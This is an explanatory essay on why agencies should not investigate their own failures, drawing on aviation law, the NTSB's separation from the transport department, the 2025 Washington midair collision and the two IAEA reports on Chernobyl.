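# Why agencies should not investigate their own failures: conflicts of interest in official incident reviews

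## What independence means and how a conflict of interest can change a finding

Independent investigation is the principle that the people who establish why an accident or other serious incident happened should be separate from both the bodies that ran the activity and those that regulated it. International civil aviation rules have included a strict form of this principle since 2016. The question of independence arises wherever an agency or company reviews an event that its own decisions may have helped cause, including in nuclear power, banking, health care, development lending, pollution control and, since 2026, artificial intelligence. Critics can usually fault such a review without accusing anyone of lying, because a review can get every stated fact right and still miss the decision that mattered.

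An invented incident helps distinguish the roles. A small airline is flying a twin-engined turboprop in January when a fuel valve sticks in the cold and one engine stops. The captain skips a line of the checklist and lands short of the runway, and eleven passengers are injured. Two years earlier, the national aviation authority had approved the valve using the manufacturer's own test data, which only went down to minus ten degrees. The winter before the accident, another airline had written to the authority about a valve of the same type that had stuck.

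The airline here is the *operator*, the body that runs the activity. The aviation authority is the *regulator*, the public body that sets or enforces the rules for the operator. The *investigator* is whoever establishes what happened and why, which could be a separate board or a branch of the aviation authority. If it is a branch of the authority, the people who approved the valve and the people who judge that approval answer to the same director. This is *self-investigation*, an incident review by a body whose own decisions may have contributed to the incident, or by a unit under its authority. An airline that reviews its own training of the captain is also investigating itself.

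### Independence and conflict

"Independent" has two meanings that are easy to confuse. *Organisational independence* means the investigator is outside the bodies it may have to criticise and has its own appointments and budget. *Functional independence* means the investigator decides scope, evidence, conclusions and publication without another body's consent, even if it is part of an organisation it is investigating.

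An investigating body can have functional independence without organisational independence, or the reverse. Suppose an aviation authority keeps its accident branch, but a statute lets the branch chief open any file and publish any report without the director's signature. The branch has functional independence but no organisational independence. Now suppose a minister appoints a panel of retired judges and foreign engineers, writes its list of questions and can withhold its report. The panel is organisationally independent of the authority but has very little functional independence.

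Official bodies use the term more loosely. In IFALPA's *The NTSB* (2017), an article for the magazine of the international pilots' federation, the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates crashes, claims "political" and "functional" independence. Its political independence rests on protections against pressure: the five members serve five-year terms, the president can remove them only for causes such as neglect of duty, and at most three may belong to the president's party. By functional independence the board means that it is not a regulator, which is a matter of organisation. Protections against political pressure can also weaken. The legal scholar Adrian Vermeule's *Contra Nemo Iudex in Sua Causa* (2012) cites evidence that US presidents typically control policy at formally independent agencies by the end of their first term, partly through appointments.

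A *conflict of interest* is a situation in which a finding could cost or benefit the body or person making it. It exists before anybody has behaved badly. In the valve case it could take several forms:

- **Institution.** The authority stands to lose powers, budget or public trust if the report faults the approval, even if the staff who write it have nothing personal at stake.
- **Money.** An investigator owns shares in the valve's manufacturer, or the authority would face compensation claims.
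- **Career.** An investigator is on a three-year posting from the certification department, and the manager waiting there signed the approval.
- **Continued access.** An outside institute can see the airline's records only with the airline's permission, and will want that permission again next time.

Moving the investigation out of the authority removes the institutional conflict of interest, but it does not solve problems with access and may well create them.

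### Four places where a finding can bend

The *scope* of an investigation is the questions, dates and organisations it may examine. If the terms of reference cover "the conduct of the flight", an approval two years earlier falls outside them. The report will then omit the approval without saying anything false about it.

A conflict of interest can also affect which evidence is collected, because somebody has to decide whom to interview, which files to request and which tests to pay for. Interviewing the captain does the authority no harm, but pulling the certification file and asking a colleague why the cold tests stopped at minus ten makes serious trouble for that colleague. An investigator who is short of time may sincerely judge the captain's interview more urgent and leave the other airline's letter in its folder without intending to hide it.

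Investigators must also decide how far back to trace the causes of a failure. An *immediate cause* is the last act or fault before the harm, often by a pilot, plant operator or manager. A *systemic cause* is an earlier decision on design, rules, oversight or resources that made the harm possible or likely. Suppose an aircraft landed short because the captain skipped a line of the checklist for a stopped engine. The engine stopped because a valve stuck, and the valve stuck because nobody had tested it in deep cold. Nobody had tested it because the authority accepted the manufacturer's data, perhaps because parliament had cut the authority's engineering staff. All of these causes are true, and each has earlier causes, so every investigator must stop somewhere. An agency investigating itself can stop just before it reaches its own decisions, and it can nearly always defend that choice.

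Publication is the last stage at which a conflict of interest can affect a finding. The agency may release the full report or only a summary, next month or in three years, and may put the sentence about the approval in the conclusions or in an annex. A finding that nobody outside the agency reads does little to help the next airline with the same valve.

These choices build on each other, because a narrow scope limits the evidence and thin evidence limits how far back the analysis can go. Outsiders mostly can't see these choices in the published text, since reports seldom list the files that nobody opened. Readers therefore learn less from studying a single report closely than from a *paired assessment*, which lets them compare an interested body's judgement of an event with an outsider's judgement of the same event.

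In an article in IFALPA's magazine, the NTSB claims that an agency which both regulates and investigates "often neglects or minimizes any mistakes of its own". The article gives no figures for how often this happens, and the NTSB has an interest in making the claim because its separateness is its main claim to trust. Experiments with auditors are a cleaner test of whether the conflict of interest itself biases findings.

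### What a clean report is worth

Some illustrative numbers show why the slant matters to a reader. They come from no data set. Suppose that half of all incidents involve a failing by the regulator. An outsider reports the failing in 80% of the cases where it exists, and wrongly reports one in 10% of the rest. A self-investigator does so in 30% and 2%. Over 1,000 incidents, the results look like this:

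| | Outsider | Self-investigator |
|---|---|---|
| Failing exists, report finds it | 400 | 150 |
| Failing exists, report finds none | 100 | 350 |
| No failing, report finds one anyway | 50 | 10 |
| No failing, report finds none | 450 | 490 |
| Chance of a failing after "no failing found" | 100 of 550, or 18% | 350 of 840, or 42% |
| Chance the failing is real after "failing found" | 400 of 450, or 89% | 150 of 160, or 94% |

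Before opening the report, a reader should put the chance of a regulatory failing at 50%. A clean report from the outside investigator lowers that to 18%. A clean report from the agency investigating itself lowers it only to 42%, so it tells the reader little. If the agency admits a failing, the admission is credible and raises the chance to 94%, slightly higher than if the outside investigator had reported one.

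The result does not depend on the starting figure of one half. A clean report multiplies the odds of a failing by the share of real failings the investigator misses, divided by the share of blameless cases the investigator clears. A multiplier of 1 would mean the report carried no information. The multiplier is 0.20/0.90, or 0.22, for the outsider and 0.70/0.98, or 0.71, for the self-investigator. If only one incident in five involved a failing, the chance of a failing after a clean report would be 5% for the outsider and 15% for the self-investigator.

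The outsider in this example wrongly accuses the regulator more often, 50 times against 10 for the self-investigator, and a regulator that complains that outsiders do not understand its work will sometimes be right. But statistics compiled from the self-investigations would show 160 failings when there were 500.

The 2% is the weak spot in the example because it assumes that agencies almost never confess to things they did not do. That is usually sensible, but some confessions help the people who make them. Saying "We had too few staff" supports a request for a larger budget, and a new director may be happy to find fault with the last one. An agency that admits a small failing may also have a larger one it has not admitted.

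### The rule in law

An old legal maxim, *nemo iudex in sua causa*, holds that no one should be judge in their own case. Vermeule traces it to the Codex of the Roman emperor Justinian and, in English common law, to Bonham's Case of 1610. In that case, a chartered college of physicians claimed the power to fine or imprison people who practised without a licence, and apparently kept part of the fines. Chief Justice Coke objected that its censors were "judges, ministers, and parties". In *Dimes v Proprietors of Grand Junction Canal and others* (1852), the House of Lords held that the Lord Chancellor, Lord Cottenham, could not sit in a case involving a canal company in which he held substantial shares. Lord Campbell remarked that no one could suppose the shares had influenced Cottenham "in the remotest degree", but Cottenham was still disqualified. The rule requires no proof of dishonesty, so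 no one has to investigate a judge's state of mind to apply it.

Vermeule thinks the maxim that no one should judge their own case is a misleading half-truth. Legislators set their own salaries, agencies decide cases they brought, and US federal judges rule on judicial pay. Some disputes have no impartial judge, so someone with a stake in the outcome must decide them. Vermeule therefore asks whether a conflict is avoidable and, if it is, whether avoiding it would be good on balance. In accident investigation, the conflict is usually avoidable. A separate board costs money, but many countries have one.

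Aviation has gone furthest in making it a rule that agencies should not investigate their own failures. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, sets the standards for crash investigation in Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty on civil aviation. Standard 3.2 of the current edition, *Aircraft Accident and Incident Investigation* (2024), requires every State to set up an investigation authority that is "independent from State aviation authorities" and from any other entity "that could interfere with the conduct or objectivity of an investigation". IFALPA's summary for pilots, *ICAO Annex 13 at a Glance* (2026), uses the same wording.

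ICAO's Council adopted the requirement for an investigating body separate from the regulator on 22 February 2016, and it became applicable on 10 November that year. A US law had separated the NTSB from the transport department more than four decades earlier, in 1974. The older text, ICAO's *Annex 13* (2010), gave investigators independence in conducting an investigation but did not require a separate body. According to ICAO's *Proposal for the amendment of Annex 13* (2013), 54.4% of States had enacted nothing to provide for the investigator's independence, and 26.8% had not designated an investigating agency in law.

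Annex 13 also addresses each of the four points where a conflict of interest can change a finding. The investigation authority determines the extent of the investigation. The State must give it unrestricted access to all evidence without delay, which was only a recommendation in the 2010 edition. On request, the States where the aircraft is registered and where the operator is based must supply information on any organisation whose activities may have directly or indirectly influenced the flight, which would include the office that approved the valve. The investigating State must publish the final report, within twelve months if possible. If it misses that target, it must issue a public statement on each anniversary of the accident.

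Under the standard, a ministry may still supervise the investigator's "finances, administration, policies and working methods", as ICAO explained in its 2013 proposal. In Hong Kong, for example, investigators used to form a division of the Civil Aviation Department. The government then set up a separate authority under its Transport and Housing Bureau, and the Flight Safety Foundation reported that the change brought the territory into compliance with Annex 13. An investigator separated from the regulator can thus still be under a transport ministry. Whether such a ministry counts as an entity that "could interfere" depends on what else it runs.

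Article 4 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 996/2010* (2010) is more specific. The investigation authority must be functionally independent of the authorities responsible for certification, licensing, air traffic control and aerodrome operation, among others, and of anyone whose interests or missions could conflict with its task. It may neither seek nor take instructions on an investigation. Member States must give it a budget that lets it do its work, and give its investigators a status that guarantees their independence. According to a recital to the regulation, the purpose is to avoid any conflict of interest and any external interference in determining the causes.

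Besides requiring independence, both sets of rules separate learning from blame. Under Annex 13, the sole objective of an investigation is to prevent accidents, and it must stay separate from any proceedings to apportion blame or liability. One reason is that the captain who skipped the checklist line is the best witness to why it happened, but a captain who expects the interview to be used in court will say as little as possible. ICAO gives the same reason for restricting the release of witness statements and cockpit recordings, since people may stop speaking openly to investigators if this material is used for other purposes. A national authority can still order disclosure if it judges that the benefit outweighs the harm to future investigations.

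A search for blame also tends to stop once it has found a person and a broken rule, which usually means it stops at the immediate cause. Separating the investigation from blame lowers the stakes for everyone with something to lose, including the regulator, but it doesn't remove them, because an authority that escapes every lawsuit can still fear bad publicity. A "no blame" investigation still has no excuse for leaving out the regulator's role. Under Annex 13, naming a cause doesn't imply fault, so an investigator can name the approval of the valve as plainly as the captain's omission.

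### What insiders bring

There is a serious case for self-investigation. The authority's engineers already know the valve, the test standard and the people who wrote it, while an outside board may need months to learn the same things. The engineers have access to the files, and they can start the same afternoon and ground every aircraft with that valve by evening. Colleagues may tell them things that they would never tell an outsider. An agency that has worked out its own mistake may also fix it with more conviction than one that has been sent a list of recommendations. Vermeule makes the general point that people with a stake in a decision have the strongest incentive to gather information about it, so screening out bias often screens out knowledge too. Self-investigation is also cheaper. Players call their own lines in the early rounds of local tennis tournaments because referees for every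 match would be too expensive. Most incidents are similarly minor, and nobody proposes a national board for each of them.

Much of this supports involving insiders in an investigation, but not necessarily letting them write its conclusions. Christopher Hart, as chairman of the NTSB, said that the operator, the manufacturer, the unions and the regulator all help to develop the facts, but the board then analyses them without those parties. They may file their own analysis in the public docket, where anyone can compare it with the board's. Article 8 of the European Union's regulation similarly lets aviation regulators take part as advisers if they have no conflict of interest, but gives them no right to attend meetings where causes are determined or recommendations drafted. Insiders excluded from the analysis still seem reasonably willing to adopt the remedy. The NTSB cannot compel anyone to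 act, yet Hart put the rate of favourable responses to its recommendations above 80%. Obtaining evidence is a harder problem, because the regulator still holds the letter about the stuck valve and the outside board has to know enough to ask for it.

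## How US crash investigation was separated from the transport department

The United States took about half a century to give its crash investigators a separate agency. The Air Commerce Act of 1926 made the Department of Commerce responsible for finding the causes of aircraft accidents, and in 1940 the job moved to the Civil Aeronautics Board, according to the NTSB's *History of The National Transportation Safety Board*. In 1967 Congress merged the federal transport agencies into a new Department of Transportation and set up the NTSB to investigate air, road, rail, waterway and pipeline accidents. Congress called the board independent but put it inside the department, which also included the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA).

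The FAA has more to lose from a crash investigation than most regulators because it also runs air traffic control. It certifies aircraft and licenses pilots, and its Air Traffic Organization employs the controllers. After a collision, the agency could be at fault both for its rules and for what its controllers said on the radio.

The Independent Safety Board Act of 1974 took the NTSB out of the Department of Transportation. Congress reasoned that the board might have to criticize the department's operations or policies, and that no agency could do this properly unless it was "totally separate and independent from any other" (statute quoted in *Fly By*, Featherston and Sterman's television investigation of the board). The department's responsibilities were so broad that almost any serious accident might expose a fault in something it ran or regulated.

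In the findings at the start of the Act, Congress made an argument about structure that would hold even if every official had behaved well. It cited no case in which the department had suppressed a report or softened a conclusion about cause. Elias (2006), in *Reauthorization of the National Transportation Safety Board*, a report for Congress, adds that a separate board can criticise the department without the public suspecting it of protecting a parent agency. The House of Lords had disqualified Lord Cottenham in 1852 on much the same reasoning.

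### A board that can only persuade

The president nominates the five members and the Senate confirms them for staggered five-year terms. The law allows no more than three members from one party and requires at least three to have technical qualifications, professional standing and knowledge of transport safety. Members may stay on after their terms end until a successor takes over. Seats still go empty, and in June 2006 Elias reported two vacancies and no permanent chairman.

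Staff investigators gather the evidence and put the factual material in a public docket. The members then vote on the findings, the probable cause and the recommendations at a public meeting. Only three members attended one such meeting, where the board's chairwoman, Jennifer Homendy, said that members and staff were discussing the draft report together for the first time (*Opening Remarks on the Investigation into the Midair Collision*, 2026).

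The NTSB cannot change a safety rule or ground an airline. It issues recommendations, and the recipients decide whether to follow them. One advantage of this limited power is that the board has no safety rules of its own to defend. If the NTSB had approved the fuel valve in the invented example, it would be partly responsible the next time a valve stuck, and Congress would need another board to investigate independently.

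By August 2024 the NTSB had issued more than 15,500 recommendations and closed over 12,700. In 82% of the closed cases, the recommended action had been carried out. That is a high rate for advice, but it excludes the roughly 2,800 recommendations still open and doesn't reflect delays. For example, after a fuel tank exploded on TWA flight 800 in 1996, the board recommended making tanks less flammable, and the FAA proposed a rule in November 2005.

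Some refusals of NTSB recommendations are reasonable. The NTSB wanted airlines to put children under two in restraints, which would have required families to buy them a seat. The FAA replied that the extra fare would lead some families to drive instead, which is arguably more dangerous than flying. The NTSB can consider one accident at a time because it doesn't write the rules, while the FAA has to consider a rule's wider effects. In the early 2000s, the NTSB tried to narrow this gap by working with transport agencies while it drafted its recommendations. Elias reported that critics told Congress the board would start to avoid recommending things the agencies found difficult. Their concern was reasonable, because a board that can't enforce its recommendations is tempted to make ones it expects agencies to accept.

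### TWA Flight 514

An early test began before the law changed and ended after it. On 1 December 1974, a TWA Boeing 727 approaching Dulles airport, outside Washington, hit a ridge in Virginia, killing all 92 people aboard. A controller had cleared the crew for the approach when they were 44 miles from the airport. The crew thought this meant they could descend at once to 1,800 feet, the minimum altitude for a later part of the approach. The controllers expected them to stay higher until they reached that part. The ridge, which the plane had to cross first, rose almost to 1,800 feet.

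In its accident report of November 1975, the NTSB gave the crew's early descent as the probable cause and traced it to unclear air traffic procedures, which had left pilots and controllers with different ideas about who was responsible for keeping the aircraft clear of the ground. The NTSB also criticised the FAA for failing to resolve this confusion, which the FAA had known about for several years.

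The members split over the controllers' share of the blame. The majority largely cleared them because the procedures as written made the crew responsible for their own altitude on that stretch. The minority argued that the controllers had been directing the flight by radar and should have given it an altitude restriction. Both positions were defensible, and readers could see them. If the FAA had investigated, it would have decided whether its own employees were at fault.

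We cannot tell from TWA 514 what the Act of 1974 changed, though. The investigation began while the board was still part of the department and ended after it had left, and the members might have been just as blunt about the FAA if the board had stayed.

The crash also exposed a conflict of interest in how the FAA learned about mistakes. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had nearly hit the same ridge for the same reason. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's. The FAA responded in 1975 with a scheme for reporting such close calls, but pilots and controllers were reluctant to report their errors to the agency that could punish them. In 1976 NASA, which had no power over their licences, took over the scheme.

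### The collision over Washington

On 29 January 2025 an Army Black Hawk helicopter and a regional jet, American Airlines flight 5342, collided half a mile from Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing all 67 people aboard the two aircraft. The helicopter was following Route 4, a charted path along the Potomac. The jet's crew had agreed to switch to runway 33, whose approach crosses the river. The helicopter's instructor pilot told the controller twice that he had the jet in sight and would keep clear of it, but he was probably looking at a different aircraft. One controller was handling both the aeroplanes and the helicopters, although the tower had enough staff on duty to split the job.

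The NTSB put the FAA first among the causes of the collision. According to its *Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter*, the probable cause was that the FAA had placed a helicopter route close to a runway approach path, had failed to review its routes and data regularly, and had failed to act on recommendations to reduce the risk of a collision. The board also blamed the air traffic system's overreliance on pilots to see and avoid each other. Its other causes included the pilot's misidentification of a light, the controller's excessive workload, and the Army's failure to make its pilots aware of altimeter errors.

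The geometry alone was alarming. A helicopter at 200 feet, the maximum for that part of Route 4, would pass about 75 feet below a jet on the normal glide path to runway 33 if it kept to the eastern shoreline, and closer still if it drifted towards the middle of the river. Homendy (2026), in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, gave Congress the report's full analysis, including what was in the records available to the FAA:

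| Record | What it contained | What the FAA had done with it |
|---|---|---|
| Radar tracks, January 2018 to February 2025 | 4,067 encounters within 1,000 feet between aeroplanes and helicopters on Routes 1 or 4, including 348 within 500 feet | Had not used the tracks to count close encounters |
| Automated proximity data, October 2021 to December 2024 | An average of 390 cases a month within one nautical mile sideways and 400 feet vertically | Had not actively monitored them |
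| Automated risk reports, June 2022 to May 2025 | 874 reports for the area around the airport | Classed none as a near midair collision |
| Pilots' voluntary reports, February 2020 to October 2024 | 85 reports of close calls between helicopters and aeroplanes | Had access to such reports but did not identify the risk |

Some of these periods run past the collision, so not every entry was a missed warning. Hindsight also makes the pattern look clearer than it was. Close encounters are routine at a busy airport where pilots may legally keep their own distance by eye, and in earlier research 81–87% of controllers' conflict alerts were nuisance alarms. If the NTSB had only the radar data, the FAA could fairly reply that a dangerous location is easy to identify after a collision there.

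But some of the FAA's own controllers had found it beforehand. Homendy told the board's final meeting that "for years, no one listened", KTVZ reported. After a military helicopter and a regional jet nearly collided in the same area in 2013, a working group of controllers from the airport's tower proposed moving or eliminating that stretch of Route 4, and repeated the advice in later years. Members recalled that senior management gave them no explanation of why it wasn't adopted. The group also asked the FAA to mark collision "hotspots" on the helicopter chart, but the agency refused because its charting specification reserved that term for hazards on the ground. FAA rules required an annual review of the route chart, but the agency could not produce records of any. In 2023 the local approach-control centre asked for fewer arrivals per hour. Its manager told investigators that the request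 went no higher because it was "too political".

The NTSB was among those whose advice had not been followed. After two sightseeing aircraft collided in Alaska in 2019, it asked the FAA to require more aircraft to carry ADS-B In, equipment that receives other aircraft's position broadcasts and shows them to the pilots. In November 2024 the FAA answered that its existing requirements were adequate. The collision over Washington happened about two months later. In the NTSB's simulation, the equipment would have warned the jet's crew 59 seconds before impact. The warning they got came about 20 seconds before impact and did not indicate where to look.

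#### The FAA during the investigation

The FAA also controlled some of the evidence. Its managers took almost three and a half hours to decide that the controllers needed drug and alcohol tests, and by then the controllers had left. Federal rules still allowed alcohol testing for another four and a half hours, but the managers ordered only drug tests, for late the next afternoon. The NTSB found no sign that any controller was impaired, but concluded that the missing tests had limited the evidence. An outside investigator who arrives the next morning cannot recover that evidence.

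Homendy said the FAA repeatedly failed to provide information the board had requested, even after agreeing to. Some staff feared retaliation, and one safety specialist would not talk to investigators until her retirement was final. At the board's hearing, officials had to separate FAA managers from subordinate witnesses because of concern that the managers' presence was influencing the answers. Witnesses who were this cautious with an outside board would probably not have been franker with an investigator who reported to the same managers.

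The FAA acted quickly on the immediate danger. It restricted the airspace straight after the collision. On 14 March 2025, three days after the NTSB issued urgent recommendations, it removed the dangerous section of Route 4 from its charts, which the board recorded as going further than it had asked. FAA officials later acknowledged at the hearing that the Air Traffic Organization had missed the indicators of risk. But when the FAA reviewed domestic airports with helicopter routes after the accident, it left out the airport where the accident had happened. It told the NTSB in January 2026 that it had since analysed that airport in depth, but it had not handed over the analysis by the time of the final report.

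#### Turning the recommendations into law

The NTSB made 50 new recommendations, none of them binding. The Senate had already passed the ROTOR Act unanimously in December 2025, but in the House it fell one vote short of the two-thirds needed under fast-track rules. *NTSB chair urges Congress to pass aviation safety legislation* (Shepardson, 2026) reported that the House passed its own, broader bill by 396 to 10 in April 2026. The NTSB had objected to the original House version, partly because it did not fully adopt the ADS-B In requirement, according to *NTSB Presses Congress for DCA Safety Bill* (Ryan, 2026). The FAA's head, Bryan Bedford, told Reuters that the agency could act on the equipment without Congress but would prefer direction from lawmakers.

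Negotiators for the two chambers announced a deal on 7 December 2026. Under the terms in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Deal Reached on Bipartisan ROTOR ACT* (2026), the FAA would have to review helicopter routes nationwide, and an expert panel would evaluate the agency's safety management. Routine military flights would no longer be exempt from broadcasting their position. According to ABC News' *Congress ready to vote on aviation safety reforms* (2026), lawmakers expected to put the agreement into a year-end package that would probably come to a vote that week. Congress had not passed it as of 8 December. Even if it does, most covered aircraft would have until the end of 2031 to carry the new equipment, as IANS's *US lawmakers reach aviation safety deal* (2026) reported, and some operators could apply for up to two more years. The 2031 deadline is nearly seven years after the collision,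 and the investigators had been advocating the measure before the collision happened.

### Did separation make flying safer?

US airline travel became far safer over the decades in which the NTSB gained its independence. Woolard (2026), in *Divided by Design*, a history thesis at Drew University, argues that separating the FAA from the NTSB helped by creating a feedback loop in which the board finds failures, the regulator turns the findings into binding rules, and the next accident tests those rules. The thesis finds that the steepest declines in accident rates between 1950 and 2024 correlate closely with reforms of this kind.

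The mechanism is plausible, but falling accident rates do not show how much independence contributed. The same decades brought jet engines, better navigation, systems that warn pilots of rising ground, and new methods of crew training. Woolard accepts that the reforms interacted with such advances, and a single country's record cannot separate their effects. The thesis also dates the structural separation to the board's creation in 1967, but the NTSB remained inside the Department of Transportation for several years after that. Even if institutional changes caused the whole decline, the trend would not show how much of it came from the board's final separation from the department. Paired assessments are a better test because they compare judgments of the same accident.

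### The party system

The NTSB is much less separate in its daily work than in its formal structure. It has about 430 employees for all modes of transport, and fewer than 100 of them investigate some 1,200 aviation events a year. It cannot employ an expert on every engine and flight computer, so it relies on the *party system*, in which manufacturers, airlines, unions and others with relevant knowledge join an investigation as parties, supply staff and technical data, and help to establish the facts. They sign an agreement to cooperate and may not withhold from the board what they learn. By law, the FAA is always a party.

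The best expert on a failed part usually works for the company that made it. That engineer may very much want to find the fault while knowing that a finding against the design could cost the company hundreds of millions of dollars in court. At the end of the 1990s RAND, a policy research group, studied the system and found that it worked well enough in most cases. But RAND warned that tension between the NTSB and the FAA, or the prospect of civil lawsuits, could compromise an investigation. According to Featherston and Sterman, RAND described an "inherent conflict of interest" that might damage an investigation's integrity or the public's trust in it.

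By 2006 Elias was listing two concerns for Congress: parties to an investigation lobbied NTSB officials over the scope and wording of findings, and the board relied heavily on those parties' experts for analysis as well as fact-gathering. Some experts wanted the board to build closer ties with government laboratories and universities instead. This would reduce the conflict of interest, though university researchers are unlikely to know a production line as well as the people who work on it.

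In January 2024, a door plug, a panel filling an unused exit, blew out of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 Max 9 shortly after take-off. NTSB investigators were examining the aircraft within 22 hours. That June, the board sanctioned Boeing, a party to the investigation, for giving reporters unpublished details and speculating about the cause. Boeing remained a party but lost access to information from the investigation. The board can discipline a company this way, but it has less power over the FAA, which has a legal right to take part in its investigations and which failed to supply information after the Washington collision.

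Critics also objected that NTSB staff never visit the scene of many crashes. Featherston and Sterman found that from 2015 to 2023 the board sent nobody to at least 21.8% of fatal accidents in an average year, leaving the work to the FAA or others. The pandemic accounts for much of this, since the figure for 2020 was 77.3%. Most of these accidents involved small aircraft rather than airliners. An FAA inspector could stand in for an NTSB investigator after one basic course in accident investigation, whereas the board expected its own recruits to have worked on several complex cases. John Goglia, a former board member, said the practice risked missing critical details and that the board sometimes chose an easy probable cause to move a case along.

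One case was the October 2020 crash near Buffalo that killed the lawyer Steve Barnes and his niece. NTSB staff did not go to the scene and first looked at the recovered wreckage about six weeks later. They concluded that the pilot had lost control "for undetermined reasons". Joe Sedor, the chief technical adviser in the board's aviation office, maintained that they lost no information by staying away. On the party system in general, he answered, "We do not delegate the investigation."

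That reply is accurate about who draws the conclusions but less convincing about who collects the evidence. Whoever is at the scene decides what to photograph and which parts to keep, and an analyst in Washington cannot ask for a part that nobody noticed. More investigators would help more than another rule about independence. Homendy gave this reason when she asked Congress for the resources in 2022.

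### Who can remove the investigators

In May 2025, during the Washington investigation, the White House removed Alvin Brown, a Democrat and the NTSB's vice chairman. The board's members are protected against removal without cause. Courts had upheld protections of this kind since *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 Supreme Court decision about the Federal Trade Commission.

That precedent no longer stands. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled six to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* that presidents may dismiss members of independent executive agencies even where Congress has limited their removal by law, according to Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Rules “Independent” Executive Agencies Unconstitutional* (2026). The case concerned an FTC commissioner. In a separate, narrower ruling the same day, the Court found that the administration had not given a Federal Reserve official a chance to answer the case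 for her dismissal, according to Bomboy's *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* (2026).

Whether the main ruling covers the NTSB depends on whether the agency exercises executive power. Its best argument that it does not is that it regulates nobody. Chief Justice Roberts accepted that not every office Congress creates has executive power, but his examples were courts and the Federal Reserve, according to Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026). Besides investigating, the NTSB hears appeals from pilots and others against FAA decisions on their certificates, which looks more like government power than writing a report does. The day after the ruling, the Court declined to review the firing of a member of the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' appeals, as Law360's *Justices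 Won't Hear MSPB Case After Slaughter Decision* reported. That decision does not settle the NTSB's status, but its board members would be unwise to rely on the old protection against being fired.

There is no sign that Brown's removal softened the Washington report, which listed the FAA first in the probable cause eight months later. This is only modestly reassuring, because the decisions the board criticised most heavily dated from before the administration took office in January 2025, so the finding did the White House little harm. A harder test would be a crash that investigators trace to a decision by the sitting president's appointees. The Act of 1974 ensured that the transport secretary could not dismiss the people investigating the department, but the president appoints both the secretary and the head of the FAA, and may now be free to dismiss the investigators at will.

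## Chernobyl: the Soviet explanation of 1986 and its revision in 1992

The first international report on the Chernobyl disaster relied almost entirely on what Soviet officials said. Its experts had no powers like those of the NTSB, which can send its own staff to a crash site and demand records from the FAA.

Unit 4 of the Chernobyl nuclear power station, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded during a test at 01:23 on 26 April 1986. That August, Soviet scientists explained the accident to more than 500 experts in Vienna at a meeting of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which both promotes nuclear power and advises on its safety. The agency's International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group (INSAG) then had one week to write its report, with Soviet experts available to answer questions. The *Summary Report on the Post-Accident Review Meeting on the Chernobyl Accident* (1986), known as INSAG-1,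 blamed the accident mainly on plant staff who had broken the rules. The group's later report, *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), or INSAG-7, revised that conclusion and put much more weight on the reactor's design.

Six of INSAG's thirteen members in 1992 had also been members in 1986. Because much the same group wrote both reports using different evidence, the reports are not a paired assessment in the usual sense.

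### How a shutdown could raise the power

A reactor runs on a chain reaction, in which splitting uranium atoms release neutrons that split more atoms. *Reactivity* is positive when the reaction is growing, zero when it is steady and negative when it is shrinking. In the Chernobyl design, called the RBMK-1000, blocks of graphite slowed the neutrons, which made them more likely to split uranium atoms. Water flowed up through the core to carry away the heat and also absorbed some of the neutrons.

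When the water boils, steam bubbles, which engineers call voids, replace some of the liquid. Steam absorbs far fewer neutrons than liquid water, so in this design more steam left more neutrons to split uranium. The *void coefficient* is the change in reactivity divided by the change in the share of steam in the coolant. If it is positive, extra steam raises the power, and extra power makes more steam.

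The danger of a rise in reactivity depends on β, the small fraction of neutrons that emerge after a delay, often of several seconds. While reactivity stays below β, the reaction can grow only as fast as these delayed neutrons allow, and the controls can usually keep up. Above β, the reaction can grow without them, and the power can multiply within a second. The designers had calculated that losing the cooling water would add at most about 2β before reactivity turned negative and the reactor shut itself down. Later calculations, the first from 1980, put the effect at about 5β and did not show this reversal. At high power, the heating of the fuel counteracted the void effect, but it no longer did below about a fifth of full power, and the test took place at 6%.

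The control rods had a separate fault. Operators lower these rods into the core to absorb neutrons and slow the reaction. Most RBMK rods had a length of graphite hanging beneath the absorbing section. When such a rod was fully raised, the graphite sat in the middle of the seven-metre core, with 1.25 metres of water above and below it. As the rod came down, the graphite pushed out the water below it. This removed a neutron absorber from the bottom of the core before the rod's absorbing section had got far into the top. An emergency shutdown, or scram, could therefore speed up the reaction in the lower core for several seconds.

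This "positive scram" mattered only if most of the rods were up. The plant used a number of rods, called the operating reactivity margin, to express how much absorbing capacity was still in the core. A scram strongly reduced reactivity when the margin was about 30 rods, but added reactivity for the first eight seconds when it was 7. The rules required a shutdown at 15, and a later calculation put the margin just before the explosion at 8.

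The two accounts therefore disagree about what the emergency button did. According to INSAG-1, the power began to climb at about 01:23:30, and the staff pressed the button ten seconds later, too late to stop the rise. A Soviet commission that reported in 1991 found that no readings had required intervention before someone pressed the button, and that pressing it started the accident. The commission could not establish why anyone had pressed it. INSAG was more cautious, and thought that falling coolant flow had probably added some reactivity first, but that the rods were "probably a decisive contributory factor".

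### The charges against the staff

INSAG-7 went back through the violations listed in the first report:

| Point | INSAG-1 (1986) | INSAG-7 (1992) |
|---|---|---|
| Running below 700 megawatts | Rules forbade it | No rule forbade it, though one should have |
| Switching off the emergency core cooling | A violation | Allowed with the chief engineer's approval, which the staff had; no effect on the accident |
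| Running all eight main pumps | A violation | No rule against using eight, but some pumps exceeded flow limits |
| Blocking the automatic shutdown on loss of both turbines | A key violation; the shutdown "would have saved the reactor" | Procedures required the block at low power; the shutdown might have destroyed the reactor sooner |
| Changing the steam-drum protection | Staff disabled it | Staff broke a rule on the water-level setting, but a second level of protection still worked |
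| Fall in power to 30 megawatts | Staff error | No clear error; cause unknown |
| Too few rods in the core | Staff had a printout showing this and carried on | A violation, but staff probably did not know the figure |
| Testing at 200 megawatts instead of 700 or more | Staff should have stopped | Staff should have stopped |
| Rod design | Missing from the Soviet account | Probably decisive |
| Positive void coefficient | A hazard that staff made worse | A basic cause of the instability |

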